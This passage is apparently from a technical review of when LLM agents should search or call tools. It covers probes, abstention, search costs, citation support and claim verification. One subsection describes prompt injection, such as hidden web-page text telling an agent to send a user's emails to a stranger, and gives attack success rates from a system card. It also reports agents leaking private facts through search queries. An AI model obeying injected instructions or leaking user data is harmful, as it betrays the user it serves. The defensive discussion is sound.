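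Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes on 900 tasks for six models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks covered calculation, factual knowledge and procedures such as tracing a program. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 new tasks, and probes trained on only 90 tasks still reached at least 0.81. Reading a probe added less than a millisecond, since the model has to process the question anyway.

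The researchers also compared the probe with three other signals on one model, Qwen3-4B. They set a threshold on each signal to decide whether the model's reply would begin with a sentence saying that it needed a tool or one saying that it didn't. With no such help, the model made 0.94 tool calls per task and got 89.2% right. The table compares accuracy at similar numbers of calls:

| Signal | Accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task | Accuracy at about 0.5 calls per task |
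|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Probability of "No" when asked whether it can manage without tools | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | No such setting | 82.4% |
| Probability that the reply starts with a tool call | 85.6% | 78.4% |

The model stated the same confidence score for many tasks, so three different thresholds produced exactly the same result. This meant a developer could not finely adjust the number of tool calls.

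The high AUROCs may be partly due to the choice of tasks. Many of the hard factual questions concern invented people and events, which are probably easier to spot than real but obscure ones. On six standard question-answering datasets, probes trained on each dataset reached only 0.64 to 0.84. Sun and colleagues also trained a probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and it scored 82.2% at one comparable setting, against 84.8% for the original probe. The original probe therefore seems to detect something about the particular model, but much of its success could come from recognizing questions that look difficult.

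In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between kinds of question, with their probes working better on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA. A long multiplication looks hard, while a question about an obscure fact can look just like one about a famous fact.

One model, Qwen3-8B, made the wrong choice about whether to use a tool on 30.5% of TruthfulQA questions. Using the probe to force or block tool calls reduced this to 19.9%. The improvement is more modest than it sounds, because never searching would have been wrong on only about 26% of the questions, the share on which the model needed a tool. On arithmetic, the probe reduced wrong choices from 41.6% to 9.4%, while never using the calculator would have been wrong on about 14%. Most of the original errors arose because the model did not act on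 information that the probe could read from its activations.

Single steps of longer tasks are also hard to judge. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe on GPT-OSS missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that required a tool, or 26%. It also predicted a tool call on 225 of the 966 steps that didn't need one. An agent that relied on the probe alone would miss too many necessary calls, though the probe could still pick out steps for a second look.

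### Rarity and recency

A developer can also estimate $p$ from the subject of the question, without looking at the model's output. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured the popularity of each subject by its Wikipedia page views. Models did much worse on rare subjects, and increasing model size helped mainly with popular ones. Searching helped with rare subjects but sometimes led a model to a wrong answer when it would have been right without searching. Searching only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold therefore improved accuracy and reduced the number of searches.

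This pattern fits the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for facts that appear only once in the training data. But popularity is an indirect measure, because the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. Cheng, Fan and colleagues found many such cases among the four models they tested. Newer work has therefore moved towards using signals from the model itself. Popularity may still be useful when a developer can't see a model's activations or token probabilities.

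Models also tend to know less about recent events. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable events from 2015 to 2025. Accuracy fell noticeably for events from 2023 onwards, around when most of the models' training data ends, and most models refused to answer more often. So a model may recognize that it lacks information about a new event. But Sabiá-3 often refused to answer about events that its training should have covered, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

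### Live estimates and labels for training

An agent must estimate $p$ before it answers each question. It has no reference answer, and the estimate has to take less work than the checks it saves. During training, a developer can instead label each question once by comparing several of the model's sampled answers with a known answer. These labels can separate questions that need a search from those that don't, or serve as training examples for a probe. Some training methods build these labels, or a confidence threshold, into the reward.

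The labels depend on how strict the developer is. Cheng, Fan and colleagues ran each question ten times and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The label therefore shows whether the model is very reliable on a question, which is a stricter standard than whether a check would be worthwhile.

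Labels also go out of date as training changes the model. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, dealt with this by repeatedly refitting a probe during reinforcement learning. The probe estimates $b$, the chance that the model could answer without searching. Its labels come from having the model answer calibration questions with search turned off. A second probe estimates $d$, the chance that deleting the search results would change the answer. The reward for a correct answer is then

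$$\text{from memory: } 1 + \alpha b \qquad\qquad \text{after one search: } 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights that the developer chooses. Further searches incur a small penalty, and a wrong answer always scores less than a correct one. If the two weights are equal and the answer depends entirely on the search results, so that $d = 1$, searching earns more whenever $b$ is below 0.5. The reward thus favours memory on questions the model can already answer and searching on the rest.

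The researchers refitted both probes every 25 training updates, using 300 questions reserved for this. By update 150, a version of the first probe without refitting ranked questions no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.50 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The refitted versions reached 0.79 and 0.80. A probe that works well before training may therefore be useless afterwards.

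On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with *Search-G1* got 51.2% right with 1.86 searches per question, while the researchers' version of *Search-R1* got 41.7% right with 3.09. Several other methods came close to *Search-G1* in accuracy, and its lead over the best of them was not statistically clear. Refitting mattered less for the final answers than one might expect from the probe's collapse. On another dataset, the smaller model scored 36.8% with refitting; without it, the model scored 35.7% and made about 0.4 more searches per question. Removing the estimate of memory from the reward reduced the score to 33.9%. All these results are for short questions and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so they may not carry over to the live web.

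One number per question is not enough for a long answer, which may contain dozens of claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to mark how reliable each step of their reasoning was, a method they call calibration-aware generation. The training data took several steps to make:

1. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program called VeriScore split each reasoning step into claims and checked them with a search engine.
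3. Steps with a large enough share of supported claims received a "reliable" label, and the others an "unreliable" one.
4. GPT-5 rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything based on unreliable steps.

The researchers then trained the model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. They run the resource-intensive searches only once, to make the training data. After training, the model produces its own labels as it writes.

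This raised Qwen3-14B's average score on five sets of long-answer questions from 67.5 to 73.1. The score rewards both accuracy and making enough correct claims. With the rewritten answers but without the labels, the score was about 69.7, so the labels seem to help. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the main test scores, so part of the gain could come from learning what VeriScore accepts. The method also leaves out doubtful claims instead of checking them. An agent with a search tool could presumably use the same labels to decide which claims to look up, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

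### Confident but outdated memory

All these signals can fail when a fact changes after training. A model trained before NumPy 2.4.0 removed `numpy.trapz` may output in all eight samples that the function still exists, with high token probabilities and high stated confidence. A probe trained on labels from old reference answers would also classify that claim as known.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company owners and the chairs of organizations to test whether various signals could identify facts that had changed since each of six models was trained. Token probability, entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and disagreement among samples all performed close to chance, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54. Probes designed to detect uncertainty or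 errors did little better, at 0.53 to 0.57. On average, the models were more confident in 31% of their outdated answers than in the typical correct answer. A model recalls an outdated fact in much the same way as a current one, so there is little reason to expect its confidence to be lower.

A probe trained specifically on changed facts scored 0.83 to 0.95. The model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training, so the probe must be detecting something else, perhaps signs that the person in a post is likely to be replaced. The questions also name a year, as in "Who coaches PSG in 2026?", which could reveal that they concern a time after the training data ends. Elbadry and colleagues limited this effect by training and testing the probe only on years after each model's cutoff. However, users often leave out the year, and the results cover only four kinds of fact.

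A simpler correction is to consider how often such facts change. If $p_0$ is the chance that the model's memory was right at its cutoff and $s$ is the chance that the fact has stayed the same since then, then roughly

$$p \approx p_0 \times s$$

Suppose a model was 95% likely to know a team's coach at its cutoff, and 30% of coaches leave each year. After two years, $s = 0.7^2 = 0.49$, and $p$ falls to about 0.47, though the model may still name the old coach in every sample. For a person's birthplace, $s$ stays close to 1, so the original estimate is still usable.

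Estimating $s$ requires knowing how old the model's information is, which can be difficult. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. Models can also state a cutoff that is too early. In one case, a model gave health guidance based on older, less protective limits with no sign of doubt. For facts that can change, an agent should therefore treat the age of its information as a reason to check, even when every measure of confidence is high.

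## What unnecessary checks cost

An agent that checked every claim would never have to estimate $p$ and would miss few useful checks, but many of its checks would waste time and money. Needless searches can also lead an agent to answer a question that it would otherwise have recognized as unanswerable.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Researchers at Apple and Duke University tested how search affects abstention. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, collected 594 unanswerable questions and matched them with 594 answerable ones of similar meaning and length. On an unanswerable question, the right response was to abstain, which could include asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption. The table gives an example of each kind and the average share of correct abstentions:

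| Kind of question | Unanswerable example | Answerable example | Pairs | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? | 146 | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? | 192 | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | 256 | 27.7% | 22.0% |

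Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and several from the Llama and Qwen families, answered every question with and without search. With search, a model could query a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

With search, the models' average score on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these changes relative to the starting scores, as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%. In percentage points, they are 13.3 and 7.0. If every correct response counts equally, search therefore helps overall when fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. The loss may be slightly overstated, because the nine models' abstention scores without search average about 54%, not 54.7%.

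Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average. Those eight did no worse on questions with unknown answers, but lost about four points on questions with false premises and about four on questions with missing context. Changes this small are hard to measure with an automatic grader. A person who regraded 100 of GPT-4o-mini's responses disagreed with the grader on 16.

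Newer models also refuse correctly less often when they search. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on the 889 questions in *HopRefusalBench*. Each question takes two to five steps of reasoning, and one step has no valid answer. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. Search lowered the share of correct refusals for nine of the ten models. Qwen3.6-27B had one of the largest falls, from 34.4% to 16.2%.

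Depending on the model, search overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of correct refusals and turned 4.2% to 16.9% of the other responses into correct refusals. Search was less harmful than these ranges suggest, because most responses were not correct refusals to begin with. For every 100 questions, GPT-5.4 lost about ten correct refusals and gained about seven. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and gave them a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a current agent with better tools might lose less.

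Search results can mislead a model when they contain something that resembles an answer. When Xie, Gopinath and colleagues asked Kimi-K2 for the coordinates of Atlantis without search, it replied that nobody had confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania. GPT-4o-mini, when asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, first pointed out that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian and Chinese water dragons and explained that these lizards eat small rodents.

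Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign of a problem with the question. When all the retrieved documents contained such a sign, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when none did. The documents may not explain the whole difference, since obvious flaws are easier to recognize and probably also easier to find warnings about.

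### Tokens Per Correctness

To compare the benefits of search with its costs, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues introduced a measure called Tokens Per Correctness, or TPC. It divides the total cost of a set of responses by the number that are correct, counting both right answers and right abstentions:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q (g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model generates, $x_q$ is the number it reads (including search results), and $s_q$ is the number of searches. An input token counts as a quarter of an output token, and a search counts as 500 output tokens. A lower TPC is better.

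Suppose a model answers ten questions from memory, reading 100 tokens and writing 150 for each. Each response counts as $150 + 0.25 \times 100 = 175$ tokens. If six are correct, TPC is $1{,}750 / 6 \approx 292$. If the model instead searches once per question, reading 800 tokens and writing 200, each response counts as $200 + 0.25 \times 800 + 500 = 900$ tokens. If seven are correct, TPC is $9{,}000 / 7 \approx 1{,}286$. Searching therefore adds 7,250 tokens for one more correct response. Under the decision rule, whether the gain is worth it depends on the harm of an error, which TPC leaves out.

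Across the nine models, search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave o4-mini its own built-in search tool and varied the maximum number of searches:

| Maximum searches | Correct responses | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Allowing more than three searches nearly doubled the cost and did not improve accuracy. The researchers also took correct responses from six models and removed searches from the end to see how few were needed. The models averaged 0.62 searches per response, when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about one extra search for every four correct responses. The unnecessary searches also could not have been identified in advance.

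TPC has to be read alongside accuracy. Half of the questions in this test are unanswerable, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would be right half the time using only a few tokens per question, and would have a better TPC than any of the nine models.

The figure of 500 tokens per search also doesn't match the paper's assumed prices. At $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. A figure of 500 would be right for a model priced at $10 per million output tokens. TPC therefore understates the relative cost of a search for models cheaper than that and overstates it for more expensive ones.

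### When models search too much

More reasoning didn't help o4-mini search more efficiently. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled TPC, from 517 to 1,492, while the share of correct responses barely changed, from 60.4% to 60.0%. TPC includes reasoning tokens, so the increase doesn't show that the model searched more.

Poor sources had a larger effect. Six models averaged a TPC of 733 with the 2025 copy of Wikipedia and 2,607 with a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia. They searched much more when the results were bad, but their accuracy barely changed. With live web search, they gave the most correct answers (72.3%) but abstained on the smallest share of unanswerable questions (46.5%), possibly because the web contains more pages that seem to answer them.

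Earlier questions in a conversation affected how GPT-4o-mini responded to later ones. The model was tested on conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same question. After a series of answerable questions, it became less likely to abstain when it should. After a series of unanswerable ones, it abstained about as well as before or slightly better. In both cases, TPC rose as the conversations got longer.

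Deep-research systems, which run many searches to investigate a question, had by far the highest TPC. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research had a TPC of about 38,900, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. It gave more correct answers than GPT-4o-mini or o4-mini but abstained correctly less often. Such systems may be worth using for a difficult investigation, but they are a poor choice for a question that might have no answer.

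### How far simple fixes helped

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt and one to the documents, none of which involved training. The table gives averages for six models with search:

| Fix | Correct answers | Correct abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warn the model that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Give the warning and some examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
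| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents explaining why the information is unavailable | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three prompts raised abstention well above the roughly 52% these models achieved without search. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the models without search didn't receive the same warnings. Adding documents helped less, perhaps because the search tool often ranked them below ordinary pages. A developer also couldn't add documents to the live web.

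With the prompts, the models also answered slightly fewer of the answerable questions correctly. If all errors count equally, the prompts are worthwhile only when more than about one question in eight is unanswerable. The real threshold is probably lower, because a false answer usually does more harm than an unnecessary "I don't know". Training a model to abstain may work better than either approach, but this experiment did not test it.

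### Money and delay

Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens. If a search costs half a cent and returns 5,000 tokens, reading the results costs 2 cents, four times as much as the search. A company that handles a million questions a month and makes one needless search on a tenth of them would waste about 2,500 dollars a month.

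A rate of one in ten is realistic for some models. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) used questions that models answered correctly from memory at least 98.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku searched on 11% of them and Mistral Small on none. But Mistral Small avoided needless checks largely by making few checks at all, since it searched on only 20% of the questions that required outside knowledge. At the other extreme, *SAAS* (2026) reports two agents trained with reinforcement learning that searched on nearly every question they could have answered from memory.

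Delay may matter more to the user than a few cents. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* notes that each extra turn in an agent's loop uses tokens and adds delay, and advises developers to have the model request independent items together. If a tool call takes three seconds, ten calls in sequence take 30 seconds, while ten at once take about three. But an agent that sends all ten at once can't stop after the first useful result, so it may save time but make more needless calls.

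### Hostile pages and private details

An unnecessary web search exposes the user to prompt injection, a risk the agent would avoid by answering from memory. In a prompt injection attack, a web page contains instructions written by an attacker, such as hidden text telling the agent to send the user's emails to a stranger. Anthropic warns that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script could carry such instructions.

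Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. With extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. No attempt on Opus 5 succeeded when the browser used Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which scan incoming text and block dangerous actions. Every scenario exposed the agent to an attack, so the risk from an ordinary page is much lower.

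Repeated exposure raises the risk. In another test in the same document, a single attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Searching also sends information out. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to combine a fictional company's private documents with public web pages. A second model tried to work out private facts about the company from the agent's web queries alone. In one example, an agent searches twice for a grocery company's growth in online traffic in 2020, then includes the figure 15% in a search on another subject. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that traffic grew by 15%.

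An observer model learned at least part of a private fact from Qwen3-4B-Instruct's queries in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to do the tasks better made the leaks worse, and instructions to protect privacy had mixed results. When Gurung and colleagues added a penalty for revealing queries during training, leaks fell to 6.5% and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The leak rates are probably higher than in normal use, because they designed the tasks to tempt agents into leaking information and let the observer see every query.

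An agent can reveal something about its user even if its queries contain no private details. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) points out that a user's request and history influence which pages an agent opens, and that outside websites may be able to observe those choices.

### When instructions cause over-verification

Developers often tell an agent to double-check its work, but this can be counterproductive when a newer model already does so. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove instructions such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task" and "use a subagent to verify" (a subagent is a second agent that the first one assigns part of the work). According to the guide, Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, and these instructions make it over-verify. Removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". The same applies to requests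 to "double-check your answer" and to older software that adds a separate verification step.

Anthropic gives no figures for the savings. But according to the *System Card*, staff who tried the model before its release similarly reported that it sometimes kept rechecking answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort. They also reported overconfident and unsupported claims, so a model can check some claims needlessly while missing necessary checks on others.

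The advice doesn't apply to every model. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to answer from memory, and Anthropic suggests raising the effort or telling it to search when a question involves an unfamiliar name or a fast-moving field. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that telling Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool "if in doubt" makes it call the tool too often, and recommends saying when the tool would be useful. It also says to retest advice about one model before applying it to another. Developers who switch models should therefore run the same tasks with and without the old instructions, and compare the errors and the number of checks.

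### Would cheaper tools solve the problem?

Model prices are falling. Claude Opus 5 launched in July 2026 at 5 dollars per million input tokens and 25 dollars per million output tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less. If this continues, the price of a search may hardly matter for most questions, and faster systems could also reduce the delay.

Searching would still reduce correct abstention even if it took no time or money. In the tests by Xie, Sun and colleagues, search raised the share of unanswerable questions that GPT-5.4 answered falsely from 68.8% to 72.7%. If each false answer does 100 units of harm, as in the earlier examples, this adds 3.9 units per unanswerable question, nearly twice the 2 units those examples assumed as the total downside of a check.

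Lower prices could also worsen the problem by encouraging agents to search more. In the experiment that varied o4-mini's search limit, correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19.

Search is still worth using in general. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that turning on search raised accuracy in checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points in every setup tested. Current models abstain less with search because of how they use what they find, and the results with better prompts suggest that developers can recover much of the lost abstention.

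Developers could spend some of the money they save on reducing the other risks, such as by scanning more pages for hostile instructions or running searches on a private copy of the web so that queries never reach outsiders. But a private copy goes out of date, so it is least useful for the changing facts that most need checking.

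## Why a claim can be wrong after a search

An agent that searches at the right moment can still give a false or unsupported answer. The chance of being right after a check, $q$, stays below 1 because several things can go wrong between the question and the answer. In these examples, a user asks an agent about `numpy.trapz`:

| What goes wrong | Example | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
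| The agent sends the wrong query | It searches for "numpy trapz example" and finds only tutorials older than version 2.4.0. | A search for the release notes |
| The source is poor or false | A blog post gives the wrong version number for the removal, and the agent repeats it. | A second source that didn't copy the first |
| The agent misreads a good source | The notes for version 2.0 announce that the function is deprecated, and the agent reports that version 2.0 removed it. | Rereading the passage next to the claim |
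| The citation is real but does not contain the claim | The agent cites the notes for version 2.4.0 as evidence that the replacement runs faster, which they don't mention. | Looking for the claim in the cited text |

More searching helps with a bad query or a bad source, but not with a misreading. A user's mistake can also lead to a bad query. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* points out, in describing a February 2026 test on BBC News stories, that models have trouble correctly answering a question that contains a wrong name.

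An unsupported citation is hard for a user to notice, because the link works and the source is on the right subject. In one case, a model stated that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. According to that paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

### HalluHard

That example comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models' sources support what they write. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half are about papers with 5 to 30. A second model read each conversation and wrote two follow-up questions, so every conversation had three turns. Each question included an instruction to cite sources in the text.

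For law, research and medicine, an automated judge then checked the answers:

1. It extracted single claims along with their citations. The researchers sampled up to five claims per answer.
2. It searched for evidence on each claim in up to five rounds, stopping when it had enough.
3. It opened the full text of selected sources, including PDFs, and picked out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
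4. It decided whether the cited source existed and whether the source supported the claim. A claim failed if either answer was no.

To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of these three fields, which gave at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge looked at whole coding responses, 600 per model. A response failed if it told the user to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

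The table shows the percentage of failures for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
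| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search lowered the average rate for both models, and Opus 4.5 with search did best of all the configurations tested. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on coding and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law. Both increases are small enough to be chance with this many responses and claims. The results therefore don't show that search makes models less reliable, although both models date from late 2025 and newer ones may behave differently. OpenAI also found a decrease on FActScore, a test that uses short biographies, where GPT-5-thinking's error rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it.

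Outside coding, *HalluHard* measures whether claims are supported, so a true claim with a faulty citation also fails. A model without search has to recall its citations, which is difficult even for facts it knows. Search helps partly because it gives the model real pages to cite.

Fan and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions:

| Model | Citation wrong or invented | Source does not support the claim |
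|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims failed. At most 7.0% had a bad citation, so at least 22.5% cited a real source that did not support them, which is about three-quarters of the failures. For GPT-5.2, the figure is at least 45.2% of claims, or about 86% of failures. These figures include both misread sources and claims that appear nowhere in the source. Checking only that a citation exists would therefore miss most of the errors that remain after a search.

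One likely cause of errors after a search is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have cited papers after seeing only a summary. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains much of the gap between them. If so, some of Opus 4.5's lead may come from citing sources it could read.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the citation was real, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support judgments. Because the judge and the annotators differed on about one support judgment in eight, the 30% figure is only approximate.

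The rate is also much higher than a user would see on everyday questions, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects. OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic with browsing on. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted false claims and *HalluHard* counted unsupported ones.

Errors can persist through a conversation. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect citations in the first answer reappeared in later ones, presumably because each model could see its earlier answers and treated them as reliable. Failure rates rose over the three turns in the fields that required citations, but fell in coding as the follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

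### SealQA

Many *HalluHard* questions have a good source that the model could read more carefully. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a different problem, bad search results. Six researchers spent eight months writing questions for which Google returns conflicting answers or no correct answer. The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions, including the 111 in Seal-0, which GPT-4.1 and several other models failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts.

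The table gives the percentage of Seal-Hard questions that four models answered correctly:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-5 gained the most, and on Seal-0 it rose from 15.3% to 43.2%. Its scores may be too high, because the researchers tested it after publishing the questions and could not stop it from finding them online. They also chose the Seal-0 questions because older models failed them, which gives a newer model an advantage.

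Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy when researchers pasted Google results into its prompt rather than having it write its own queries. The same method slightly lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy, from 15.0% to 14.6%, while ChatGPT's built-in search raised it. DeepSeek-R1's losses were mostly on questions whose answers never change, where its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions with fast-changing answers, its accuracy rose from 6.2% to 7.8%. Poor results are most harmful when the model already knows the answer, which is another reason to estimate $p$ before searching.

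If search results conflict, the agent has to work out which source to believe. If they are unhelpful, meaning none of them contains the answer, it has to try another query or abstain, and access to search can make models less likely to abstain. OpenAI's o3 got 34.7% of questions right when the results conflicted and 30.0% when they were unhelpful. Other models showed similar gaps of a few points, but most of them also did slightly worse on the questions with unhelpful results when they answered without search, so those questions may just be harder.

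Models often answer incorrectly even after finding the right page. When Pham and colleagues gave models only a document that contained or implied the answer, GPT-4.1 was right 48.0% of the time and o3-mini 56.7%. Their errors came from reading and reasoning. Extra documents lowered accuracy further, especially for weaker models. With the right document placed first, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.0% when 12 misleading documents followed it and 3.9% when 30 did. GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

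Seal-Hard questions are difficult for people too. Five researchers who had not written any of the questions tried 50 of them, with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% and the best scored 64.0%, while o3 scored 28.0% on the same questions.

Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning over bad search results can reduce accuracy, because the model builds on misleading details. On Seal-0, o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but this is weak evidence of a decline because the scores represent 7, 6 and 5 correct answers out of 111. A safer conclusion is that more reasoning did not solve the problem.

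### Testing support claim by claim

An agent can catch many of these errors by comparing each claim with its evidence before answering. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, built this step into a search agent with 20 billion parameters. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools and decides what text it sees. This one keeps the full text of every document the agent has retrieved, and gives the agent an action called *verify*:

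1. The agent writes down a claim.
2. It selects stored documents that might support the claim.
3. The harness compares the claim with the text of those documents.
4. The harness records yes or no for the claim, with a reason, and shows the record to the agent in later turns.

Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples by GPT-5.4, which was guided to verify claims before marking a document as highly important. The agent can also reread stored documents without searching again.

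Harness-1 passes its chosen documents to another model, which writes the answer. An agent that writes its own answers could apply the same procedure to a draft. Suppose it has written: "NumPy 2.4.0 removed `numpy.trapz`. Use `numpy.trapezoid`, which takes the same arguments, and your script will run." Suppose also that the release notes list the removal and name the replacement, but don't mention arguments. The agent's record might be:

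| Claim | Evidence tested | Supported? | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy 2.4.0 removed `numpy.trapz` | Release notes | Yes | Keeps the claim |
| `numpy.trapezoid` replaces it | Release notes | Yes | Keeps the claim |
| Both functions take the same arguments | Release notes | No | Opens the documentation for both functions |
| The user's script will run after the change | None | No | Runs the script or removes the claim |

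A single citation at the end of the draft would have made all four claims look equally well supported. Splitting an answer into separate claims matters more as the answer gets longer. If each of ten claims has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%.

Each claim has to make sense by itself. A checker can't verify "It was removed" without the context that identifies "it". Fan and colleagues judged whole coding responses for this reason. Another part of a response might define a function, and a web search for that function alone would wrongly suggest that it didn't exist. Splitting a response into claims can also lose the connection between facts. One document may show that a library dropped a function and another that a program crashed, without either showing that the first event caused the second.

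A claim with a "yes" in the record can still be false if the selected documents are wrong. The agent also chooses which documents to test, so it can easily pick only those that support the claim. To guard against this, it should ask what it would expect to find if the claim were false, and search for that. For example, after reading that version 2.4.0 removed `numpy.trapz`, it could check whether a later release restored the function. For a scientific result, it could look for a retraction or a failed attempt to repeat the experiment.

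Finding no counter-evidence is reassuring only if the search would probably have found some had the claim been false. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true, and true claims never attract corrections. If a search would find a correction for 80% of false claims, finding none raises the probability that the claim is true to about 98%. If it would find one for only 20% of them, the probability rises to about 92%.

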